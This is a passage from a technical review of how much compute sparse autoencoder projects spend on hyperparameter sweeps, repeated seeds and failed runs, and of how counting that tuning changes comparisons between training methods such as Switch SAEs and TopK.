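Published pseudo-code can also contain bugs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thank two researchers for finding errors in an earlier version of theirs for training JumpReLU SAEs. Nothing suggests that the errors affected their own runs, but anyone who copied the earlier version may have had to retrain.

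Some bad settings harm a run without crashing it. With very large batches, the average gradient can be so small that a constant in Adam's formula, meant only to prevent division by zero, shrinks the updates. Gao and colleagues avoided this by setting the constant to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, and lowered it further for some of their largest runs "to be safe". A team that left it too high might see only slow learning and blame the learning rate.

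Other problems appear only when someone uses the SAEs for a new purpose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report learning from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. The shared seed does no harm to someone using a single SAE. But an earlier study matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed. Testing this would require training new SAEs for at least some of the layers.

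### Repeats and benchmark noise

A higher benchmark score for one SAE may be due to its design or to its seed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEBench results on Gemma 2 2B, some scores follow clear trends, but random variation makes small differences between designs hard to judge. They write that overcoming this variation takes many seeds, which is "often infeasibly expensive" for SAEs on language models. On their artificial data, where a run takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, they could train five seeds at every L0, and for most designs the spread across seeds was too small to see on the plot.

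Basic statistics gives an idea of how many repeats a comparison needs. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$ and each design has $m$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. For a true difference $\delta$ to be twice that size, each design needs

$$m = \frac{8s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. A difference twice as large as the noise needs two runs per design, one equal to the noise needs eight, and one half as large needs 32. At three GPU-hours per run, these comparisons take 12, 48 and 192 GPU-hours. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

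A trade-off curve can partly replace repeated seeds. If two designs are equally good and the noise is independent between runs, a given design has a 1 in 64 chance of beating the other at all six values of $k$. So a team with enough compute for 12 runs may learn more from training each design at six sparsity levels than from training each with six seeds at a single level, as long as it doesn't make claims about individual points on the curve.

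Noise may also explain some odd results about training data size. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. On several SAEBench tests, including automated interpretability, some SAEs trained on less data scored better than those trained on 500 million tokens. Extra data may harm these scores in some settings, but one run at each size isn't enough to rule out a lucky seed.

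### Different seeds, different latents

Repeats matter even more for claims about individual latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs by encoder direction and again by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

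Adding seeds reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, a total of 72 billion tokens, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fits the trend better than one that falls to zero. Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations, so they aren't simply junk. Anyone trying to list all of a model's features by repeating runs could use a lot of compute without finishing.

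Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. A higher $k$ and more latents both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Someone who chooses TopK to avoid searching for $\lambda$ may therefore need to train with more seeds before relying on a particular latent.

In a larger study, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, but the test was easier because only the decoder directions had to match, and the SAEs had half as many latents.

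Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones mattered less to the SAE's output. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to reconstruction. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

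Gerasimov and colleagues think the instability often comes from different choices of axes for the same space. For example, if a model uses a plane of directions, one SAE may describe it with latents that point north and east, and another with latents that point north-east and south-east. Both pairs span the same plane. Each latent would still count as matching one in the other SAE, because their cosine similarity is 0.71 and the threshold is 0.7. But in four dimensions, two sets of latents can span the same space with no similarity above 0.5. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the unstable latents from different seeds occupied much the same region of the activation space, so a claim about the region may hold across seeds even if a claim about one latent doesn't.

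Because so few latents reappear at intermediate rates, a team doesn't need 96 runs to separate stable latents from unstable ones. A latent that reappears 95% of the time has a 90% chance of appearing in both of two extra runs, and one that reappears 5% of the time has a 90% chance of appearing in neither. Two extra runs would triple the training cost, but they would identify most latents at either extreme. They would be much worse at measuring how stable an intermediate latent is.

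Repeated runs can also be used to build a better-initialized SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents most likely to reappear. After a short training run, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. A modest number of source SAEs was enough. This takes little extra compute for a team that already has repeated runs, but a team with only one SAE would have to train the others first.

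Shorter repeats would be cheaper still, but they work better for some claims than others. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction after 25 or 50 million tokens was generally very close to the result after 500 million. The latents took longer to settle. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share that closely matched the 500-million-token SAE was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Ten repeats of 50 million tokens take as much SAE training as one full run, and they could show how much reconstruction varies with the seed. They are a poor test of whether a particular latent is stable, since a missing match could be due to the short training or to the seed. (Even 29% may not be far from the ceiling, given how little the full-length runs of Paulo and Belrose had in common.)

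### How often do runs fail?

The expected cost of failures is easy to write down. Suppose each attempt fails with probability $q$, a failed attempt uses a share $u$ of a full run, and the team starts again from the beginning each time. The expected cost of one successful run, measured in full runs, is

$$1 + \frac{uq}{1-q}$$

If one attempt in ten fails halfway, this is 1.06, which hardly matters, but if half of them do, it is 1.5. Papers rarely publish $q$. Gao and colleagues say only that AuxK losses are undefined "very occasionally", and a statement that clipping was necessary doesn't reveal how many runs diverged first. These cases show that failures happen at well-resourced labs, but not whether they add 1% or 50% to the cost of a project.

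Chaudhry and colleagues come closest to reporting a count of failed runs, though for a baseline that few people use. On the artificial data with strongly overlapping directions, an L1 SAE with a separate weight for each latent collapsed to an L0 below 2 at most of the settings they tried. If those runs were trained to completion, $q$ was above 0.5 and $u$ was 1, so each usable SAE took more than two runs on average. They deliberately made this data difficult, so the failure rate for an ordinary SAE on a language model is probably much lower.

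## How much compute have published projects spent on sweeps?

The compute used for sweeps is easier to estimate than the compute used for failed runs, because many papers list the hyperparameter values tried. Published totals for seven smaller projects range from about 65 to 1,200 GPU-hours, but only one of these totals clearly includes preliminary runs. Two projects published enough information to estimate that the whole project took roughly two to four times as much compute as producing the results in the paper. The published figures for the largest collections of SAEs contain little information about sweeps.

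### Counting the baseline grids

Gao and colleagues give enough detail to count the runs they used for their baselines, the designs they compared with TopK on GPT-2 small. Each run made six or eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

| Baseline | Values in the grid | Runs | Tokens per run | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 4 learning rates, 5 L1 coefficients | 20 | 51.2 billion | 1.02 trillion |
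| Gated SAE | 3 learning rates, 5 L1 coefficients | 15 | 38.4 billion | 0.58 trillion |
| ProLU | 3 learning rates, 6 L1 coefficients, 2 gradients | 36 | 38.4 billion | 1.38 trillion |

The total is 71 runs and 3.0 trillion tokens. The researchers also tried two resampling periods for the ReLU baseline. If they tried both at every combination of the other settings, the total rises to 91 runs and 4.0 trillion tokens.

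These totals assume that Gao and colleagues trained every combination in each grid, which they don't state. They could have tried all the coefficients at one learning rate and then all the learning rates at one coefficient, which would take 31 runs and 1.3 trillion tokens with a single resampling period. The totals could also be too low, because they compare designs at both 32,768 and 131,072 latents and may have repeated the grids at several widths. They also ran similar sweeps on GPT-4 activations.

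By Mudide and colleagues' rule of six operations per weight, training an SAE with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small takes about 302 million operations per token. At that width, training on 3.0 to 4.0 trillion tokens takes about 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 630 to 840 hours on an H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second (about 40% of its peak).

The baselines used 75 to 100 times as many tokens as the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. But that SAE has about 500 times as many latents, so the baselines used 15% to 20% as much compute, measured as tokens times latents.

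Most of the baseline compute probably went into choosing learning rates. If only the run with the best learning rate was kept for each coefficient, 22 of the 71 runs ended up on trade-off curves, and the other 49 used about 70% of the tokens.

Gao and colleagues don't give the total number of TopK runs, so readers can't compare it with the baselines' total. The learning-rate plot described earlier accounts for 42 runs, but they also swept learning rates at other values of $k$ and on GPT-4.

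### Gemma Scope and other large collections

In their announcement of Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues said it used about 15% of the compute Google used to train Gemma 2 9B. Their technical paper puts it at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The two figures agree. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, 15% of its training compute is about 6.6 × 10²² operations, and 20% of GPT-3's is about 6.3 × 10²².

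The 15% figure depends on what counts as training Gemma. Gemma was trained partly on a larger model's predictions, and the figure excludes the compute used to generate them. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters and processed the same text, including that compute would roughly halve the share.

Lieberum and colleagues don't say whether their total includes sweeps, but we can roughly check it against their list of released SAEs, which covers about 450 combinations of model, location and width. Training an SAE with $n$ latents on vectors with $d$ entries takes about $12dn$ operations per token, so training one SAE for every combination would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. They released over 2,000 SAEs, an average of between four and five sparsity levels per combination. If the levels are spread evenly, the released SAEs account for 5 to 6 × 10²² operations, or roughly 80% to 90%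 of the reported total.

That leaves at most about a fifth of the total for everything else, unless the total excludes earlier experiments. A fifth could cover a lot of tuning. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips to train an SAE with 131,000 latents, so a run of 8 billion tokens took about a day. A hundred such runs would use about 7% of the reported total.

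The sweep over $\lambda$ is part of the release because it produced the different sparsity levels. Someone who needed only one level per combination could have used less than a quarter of the compute if they already knew the right $\lambda$.

The other well-known figure, 20 pebibytes (about 22 million gigabytes), measures stored activations, not compute. About 17 pebibytes hold activations from 8 billion tokens for every layer and location in the two smaller models. The rest covers longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve.

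Later collections come with less information about compute. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for the first collection, and over a trillion trained parameters, but their announcement gives no compute figure. The main grid in their technical paper has two widths and two L0 targets at three locations in every layer of five models, or about 2,250 SAEs, not counting versions for chat models and other designs.

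They saved some compute by starting new models from trained ones. The chat versions began as copies of the ordinary SAEs, and models that span several layers began with latents from single-layer SAEs. Their first method of combining those latents produced many near-duplicates, so they developed another. A count of released models leaves out the compute used on the abandoned method.

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers all layers of seven language models from Alibaba with TopK SAEs, at $k$ = 50 or 100. The layer counts imply 544 SAEs. The team used Gao and colleagues' usual weight for the AuxK loss, which may have spared them a search for that value, but their description of training gives neither the compute used nor the number of preliminary runs. He and colleagues, another group at Alibaba, list 14 Nvidia H20 chips in their training details but no hours, so the compute used for their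 SAEs is also unknown.

### What smaller projects report

Smaller projects more often report GPU-hours. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to numerical summaries of satellite data, is unusually clear about what its total covers. One sweep of 108 runs took 73 GPU-hours, or about 40 minutes per run. The researchers say they did not log the compute for preliminary runs and evaluation.

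*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports about 65 GPU-hours of training. *C²R* (2026), which tests a loss meant to stop one concept from splitting across several latents, reports 300 GPU-hours. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It reports 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours, mostly for training transcoders and storing activations for evaluation.

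| Project | GPU-hours | Chip | Preliminary runs included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* | 65 for training | RTX A6000 | Unclear |
| *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | 73 for one sweep | A100 or A40 | No |
| Chanin | About 100 for training | H100 | No, but estimated separately |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | 228 for training | A800 | Unclear |
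| *C²R* | 300 for training | H800 | Unclear |
| Balagansky and colleagues | About 480 in total | H100 | Yes |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | 1,000–1,200 in total | H200 | No |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the chips differ in speed and some totals include evaluation.

Chanin's reported experiments add up to roughly 700 to 850 H100-hours, including evaluation. He estimates that the whole project took two to three times as much, because he also tried other L0 schedules, hyperparameters and benchmark settings that didn't change his conclusions. By that estimate, the unreported work took at least as much compute as the reported work. Evaluation used most of the compute in both parts, so the ratio may be different for a project that mainly trains SAEs.

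Balagansky and colleagues also seem to have used part of their 20 GPU-days for tuning. At the speed of Chanin's longer runs, 20 GPU-days is enough to train about 60 SAEs on a billion tokens each. The main comparisons and the test of how many values of $k$ the loss needs took 11 runs, plus an unstated number of JumpReLU baselines. If there were four baselines, the published results took 15 runs, about a quarter of the 60. Their SAEs were twice as wide as Chanin's and evaluation also takes time, so tuning explains only part of the difference.

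Evaluating every candidate thoroughly adds to the compute a sweep uses. The study of concept hierarchies used about 225 GPU-hours to evaluate SAEs that had taken 65 to train. In *C²R*, a full evaluation took about an hour per SAE, half of it spent measuring reconstruction. At that rate, a 20-run sweep would need about 20 hours of evaluation, though a team could eliminate most candidates first with a quick test.

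Despite disclosure rules, some papers still don't report a project's total compute. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors whether they report enough information about compute. Its guidelines also say that papers should disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of preliminary or failed runs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* answers "Yes" and cites about 12 hours per SAE on one A100, which is useful for repeating a run but doesn't show how many runs the project needed. The satellite study also answers "Yes" while acknowledging that its total is incomplete.

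Even the unreported runs may cost very little for a small SAE. By one informal estimate, it costs about a dollar to train six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, each on 200 million tokens at a different sparsity level, including activation generation. That looks somewhat low. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* used 34 GPU-hours to train 30 SAEs on the same model, with 500 million tokens each. At that speed, the six SAEs would take 2.7 GPU-hours, or about $4 at an assumed $1.50 per hour. By either estimate, a grid of 25 runs at this scale costs less than $20.

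### When runs share activations

A sweep can take less compute than the same number of separate runs, because the language model has to process the text only once if all the runs use the same activations. The share of compute this saves depends on the width of the SAE. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, generating one activation takes about 8.3 billion operations. The table compares this with the compute used to train the SAEs in a sweep of 20 runs, in billions of operations per token.

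| Latents | Training one SAE | 20 runs with separate activations | 20 runs with shared activations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.7 | 180 | 22 | 88% |
| 131,072 | 5.6 | 279 | 121 | 57% |
| 1,048,576 | 45 | 1,068 | 910 | 15% |

If 20 training runs share the language model's activations, they take about as much compute as two and a half separate runs when each SAE has 16,384 latents. Sharing saves little at a million latents, because training the SAE then takes far more compute than running the language model.

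Generating new activations for every SAE in Gemma Scope would have taken about 7 × 10²² operations and roughly doubled the project's total compute. Using one pass for all layers and sparsity levels reduces activation generation to about 1% of the total. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

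Storing activations also lets a team choose each run's settings after seeing the previous result. For example, a researcher who wants an L0 of 64 might use each result to pick the next $\lambda$. These runs happen one after another, so they can't all train on the same live stream of activations. A team that knows all its settings in advance can train the SAEs side by side and may not need storage. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge this, but they wanted to be able to sweep sparsity separately and retrain SAEs whenever they liked.

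Storage only helps if the disks are fast enough. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of data per second, so 20 independent runs would need more than 20 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues solved this with servers that read each batch once and passed it to many training jobs. If a job crashed or fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply what it had missed. But runs don't always see the same data in the same order, which adds a little noise to comparisons between settings.

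Published run times are consistent with a large benefit from sharing activations between SAEs. The 30 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B took 1.1 GPU-hours each for 500 million tokens, compared with 12 hours in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* for the same number of tokens on a similar chip. Differences in width, model and code could explain part of the gap, but the faster project probably trained several SAEs on each batch of activations.

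### When small runs can replace large ones

A team can also search for settings on small SAEs and extrapolate to the full size. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute per token grows in proportion to $n$, so the compute for a run grows as

$$n \times n^{0.6} = n^{1.6}$$

An SAE with 1/32 as many latents therefore needs 1/256 as much compute. The table shows the effect on a 20-run search.

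| Plan | Cost in full-size runs |
|---|---|
| Search at full size | 20 |
| Search at 1/32 of the width, then one full-size run | 1.08 |
| The same, plus a check at a quarter of the width | 1.19 |
| Search at 1/32 of the width, but the full-size run has to be repeated | 2.08 |

The small search uses 8% as much compute as the final run. Repeating the final run in full uses about 13 times as much compute as the whole search, so it makes sense to put more effort into avoiding a repeat than into shrinking the search. A check at a quarter of the width uses 11% as much compute as a full run, so it saves compute on average if it lowers the chance of a complete repeat by more than 11 percentage points.

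Extrapolation works only if the team knows how the best value changes with size. The highest workable learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, but a small error in the exponent matters when extrapolating to a much larger size. If the true exponent is 0.5 and a noisy fit gives 0.4, extrapolating from 65,536 latents to 16 million gives a learning rate about 1.7 times too high, which could make the large run diverge. A lower learning rate leaves a safety margin but may slow training. Some problems, such as the instability that Gao and colleagues encountered only on GPT-4, may also not appear in small runs.

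Some teams reuse learning rates across widths instead of extrapolating. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* varied the width but used the same hand-tuned learning rates in all experiments. This saves compute, but if the best learning rate falls with width, as it does for TopK SAEs, some widths were better tuned than others.

The sparsity coefficient is harder to extrapolate. Lieberum and colleagues used a different range of $\lambda$ for their million-latent SAEs than for their series of narrower SAEs. They don't explain the change, but L0 depends on width and training length, so a range that works for narrow SAEs may produce the wrong L0s for wide ones. A million-latent SAE in Gemma Scope has 64 times as many latents as the smallest ones and trains on four times as many tokens, so one run that misses its target L0 wastes as much compute as 256 of the smallest runs.

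A learning rate that is far too high often makes the loss explode early, so the team can stop the run after using little of its compute. A poor $\lambda$, however, may become obvious only once L0 has settled, after most of the compute has been used.

At the largest scale, a team may not have enough compute for a second training run. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence even once.

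## Does counting the tuning change which method is cheapest?

Counting the tuning can change which method is cheapest, mainly when a team tunes at full size or has to repeat a large run. A search on small SAEs rarely uses enough compute to change the ranking. Tuning one method more than another is often the bigger problem, because it can distort the measured saving per run.

### The break-even rule

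Count one full-size run of an established method as one unit of compute. If a new method is $s$ times cheaper per run, each of its full-size runs costs $1/s$. It takes less compute overall only if

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}} < s$$

where $N_{\text{new}}$ and $N_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of full-size runs that the two methods need. Suppose the new method halves the cost of a run but needs five runs, while the established one needs two. The totals are 2.5 units and 2 units, so the new method loses.

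The order reverses if both teams search on small SAEs. Say that a search run costs 0.02 units with either method, because running the language model takes most of the compute at that size and a cheaper SAE saves little. Each team then trains one full-size SAE:

$$5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.6 \qquad\qquad 2 \times 0.02 + 1 = 1.04$$

The new method now takes 42% less compute. Its final run saves half a unit and each search run takes 0.02 units, so it would lose this advantage only if it needed more than 25 extra search runs. But if its final run fails at the end and the team has to repeat it, its total rises to 1.1 units and the established method again takes less compute.

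### Switch SAEs against TopK

The Switch SAE, which sends each input to one of many small expert SAEs, is a good test of the rule because it saves so much compute per run. Mudide and colleagues compared it with TopK SAEs at equal compute and a fixed $k$ of 32, so neither method needed a search for L0. They took the learning rate from Gao and colleagues' scaling rule and describe no separate tuning of the TopK baseline.

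The 22-run search for the balancing weight $\alpha$ was only for the Switch SAE, and the equal-compute comparison excludes it. The comparison also excludes any compute used to choose the number of experts, which has to be set and determines how much compute each step takes.

This search probably gave the Switch SAE little advantage in quality, because the error hardly changed with $\alpha$. The learning rate may even have favoured TopK. Gao and colleagues fitted their learning-rate rule to TopK SAEs, and it depends on the number of latents. For a Switch SAE, that number could be the total across all experts or the number in one expert. With 16 experts, the two choices give learning rates that differ by a factor of four.

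The search still takes compute. Suppose all 22 runs were full length with 24,576 latents, half with 16 experts and half with 32. The table uses the operation counts from the first section to estimate how many Switch SAEs with 16 experts a team would have to train afterwards to save as much compute as the search used.

| What the count includes | Cost of the search, in TopK runs | Switch SAEs needed to recover it |
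|---|---|---|
| SAE training only | 1.0 | 2 |
| SAE training, and new activations for every run | 8.0 | 13 |
| SAE training, and one set of activations for the whole search | 1.0 | 2 |

For a single SAE, the search would use up the whole saving on any of these counts. A team that trains one SAE for each layer of a large model would save enough to make up for the search in all three cases. The estimate somewhat favors the Switch SAE, because it reconstructs activations less well than a TopK SAE with the same number of latents.

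A later paper, *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on whether Switch SAEs save compute. Xu, Tan and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, and they gave each design the same number of operations. This allowed a TopK SAE 768 latents and a Switch SAE 24,576 latents in 32 experts. The Switch SAE did not beat the TopK SAE, whereas Mudide and colleagues had found that it had a clear advantage at equal compute.

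Xu and colleagues attribute the result to experts that learn the same features as each other. That may be right, but they describe no hyperparameter search for any of the designs, so a poor choice of $\alpha$ or learning rate could also have contributed. They also found training with one active expert unstable. If half of all Switch runs failed at the end, each usable SAE would take two full runs on average, and a tenfold saving would become fivefold.

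The paper's own design, the Scale SAE, activates several experts at once and had an error 37% to 43% lower than the next-best design at L0s of 32 to 128. It adds another setting, the number of active experts, but any number from two to eight gave similar results, so later users may not need to tune it.

### When the baseline gets less tuning

A new method can also look efficient because its inventors tuned it carefully but reused old settings for the baseline. Researchers have studied this problem more closely for optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights, than for SAEs.

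Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers for training language models with a carefully tuned AdamW, the usual choice. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Many papers claim that a new optimiser is 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and much of the difference comes from how they tuned AdamW. Several used settings from GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

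Their tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length.
2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with size or length, and tuned only those for six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for the largest models.

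A comparison can also be unfair when two methods use identical settings. AdamW worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.1, but Lion, a similar optimiser, worked best with about 0.6. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* lists a single learning rate, 0.0008, for its SAEs. Using one rate is easy to repeat, but it may suit some designs better than others.

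Small differences in tuning matter because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if loss falls as compute to the power of 0.05, then

$$\frac{\text{change in compute}}{\text{compute}} \approx \frac{1}{0.05} \times \frac{\text{change in loss}}{\text{loss}}$$

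so a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, tuning lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, or by 1.1%. By this formula, that is worth about 21% of the compute, even though the starting values were already reasonable.

Qiu and colleagues also dispute the decline to 1.1. When they used a theoretical rule to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to each model's width, three newer optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the advantage quickly disappeared.

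Worse tuning of the new optimisers at large sizes could therefore explain part of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. They checked their formula with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. Careful tuning reduces disagreements between studies but does not settle them. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also compared 11 tuned optimisers and got a different ranking, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to smaller batches and partly to less thorough tuning.

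SAE papers contain similar imbalances. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty to TopK SAEs and chose its weight separately for each configuration. Among the weights whose SAEs reconstructed at least as well as the plain TopK SAE, they kept the one with the highest interpretability score on validation data. The plain SAE had no such choice of settings.

Even a useless penalty could appear to help because of this, since the best of four runs that differ only by chance scores about one standard deviation above average. Jacquier and colleagues report final scores on separate test data, which removes luck in the choice of validation images but not luck in training. They also trained three seeds per configuration, which helps. Selection probably doesn't explain their largest gain mentioned earlier, from 0.346 to 0.474, but it might explain the gain from 0.586 to 0.594.

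A published grid can also understate the search. Chaudhry and colleagues list a long grid for their AEN-SAE, but it leaves out the minimum and maximum weights on a latent's penalty, which they fixed at 0.01 and 10. They also kept the weights equal for the first 4,000 steps and phased in the differences over the next 2,000. They may have tried other values before choosing these four.

The baseline can also get more tuning than the new method. For their Gated SAE, Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the learning rate of the plain L1 baseline on a one-layer model, then used the best value for all the Gated SAEs. This makes the Gated SAE's win more convincing, because it would probably still win with more tuning.

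### Expected performance by search budget

Comparing the best run of each method hides how many runs it took to find. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the score that someone could expect from the best of $n$ runs with randomly chosen settings. If $V$ is the score of one such run, the chance that all $n$ runs score at most $v$ is $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

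$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \,\big( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \big)$$

The experimenter estimates these probabilities from the runs already made, so the curve needs no extra training if the search was random.

Suppose a team tries four random learning rates for each of two SAE designs, all at an L0 of 64. Design A explains 76%, 77%, 78% and 79% of the variance. Design B is more sensitive to the learning rate and explains 50%, 70%, 75% and 85%. The middle columns of the table apply the formula, and the last two give the average best score over every set of $n$ different runs.

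| Runs | A, formula | B, formula | A, different runs | B, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 79.8% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 85.0% |

A is the better choice for a user with enough compute for one run, and B is better for a user with enough for three or four. The two calculations give different answers for a budget of two runs. The formula allows the same run to count twice, which lowers the expected best score. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimate is biased, and they derive an unbiased one. The difference matters most when $n$ is close to the number of runs available, which is likely for SAEs because teams often train only a few per design.

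The effect also appears in real experiments. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each of two film-review classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. In another case, they estimated that random search would take 55 tries and 18 GPU-days to match a published result, though the original paper had reported no search.

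This kind of curve suits TopK better than designs with a penalty. If the target L0 is 64, an L1 run that ends at 150 uses part of the budget without giving a comparable score. One could count such a run as failed, or use the controller from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built partly to allow comparisons at equal L0.

### How AlgoPerf counts tuning

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, includes a tuning budget in its rules. It measures how long an algorithm takes on fixed hardware to reach a target score on several tasks, such as translation and speech recognition. Its two sets of rules treat tuning differently.

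Under the external-tuning rules, entrants must submit one range of settings for all tasks. In the first competition, the organisers drew five settings from each range and counted only the best result. Every entrant therefore had the same number of tries, and a range with many bad settings was a disadvantage.

Under the self-tuning rules, each algorithm gets one run and must make any adjustments itself. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, counts all tuning time towards the score, so tuning "should save more time than it costs". The benchmark originally allowed these algorithms three times as long as externally tuned ones.

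*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, reports that five entries beat the baseline under the external-tuning rules. Under the self-tuning rules, which allowed no external tuning, only the winner was competitive with the baseline.

A newer analysis shows how much the ranking depends on the budget. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers on nine tasks. They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time it needed to reach the target, so a higher score means a faster run. A run that would take more than twice the time allowed scored zero.

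| Optimiser | Settings averaging 0.2 or less | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon is 31% faster than NAdamW if the user tunes both for each task, but 6% slower if each has to use one configuration for all tasks. With five tries or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score, because almost none of its configurations fail. These failure rates depend on the ranges that Kasimbeg and colleagues searched and on the number of hyperparameters, which varied from three for NAdamW to seven for AdEMAMix.

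Their leaderboard also includes a case where tuning mattered more than the method. The second-place entry used AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings phased in that average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so the average had almost no effect. The entry did well because it was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth of 13.

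### Defaults that everyone shares

A good reason not to count the inventors' search in a method's compute is that nobody else needs to repeat it once they have published a default that works. The search compute per SAE therefore falls with every SAE that someone trains. In the least favourable row of the Switch SAE table, training 13 SAEs saves as much compute as the search used. If people trained 130, the search would cancel only a tenth of the saving.

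The optimiser studies partly support this. Wen and colleagues found that most settings either hardly affected the loss or had the same best value at every size. For Muon, only the learning rate needed retuning as models grew. Their formula's predictions for AdamW differed from a full sweep by less than 0.003 in loss.

But the results of Qiu and colleagues show that a shared default may have to be a rule, such as Gao and colleagues' learning-rate rule for TopK SAEs, instead of a fixed number. A default can also work everywhere and still be far from the best. In the AlgoPerf study, the best single setting reached only 42% to 66% of the speed that the same optimiser reached with a separate setting for each task. SAE defaults may do better, because the layers of one language model probably differ less than tasks like translation and medical imaging do.

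The argument works well for $\alpha$ in the Switch SAE, since reconstruction barely depends on it. It works less well for $\lambda$, because users still have to adjust a published value to reach the L0 they want. It doesn't work for a design that only its inventors use, because the tuning compute can't be spread over other users.

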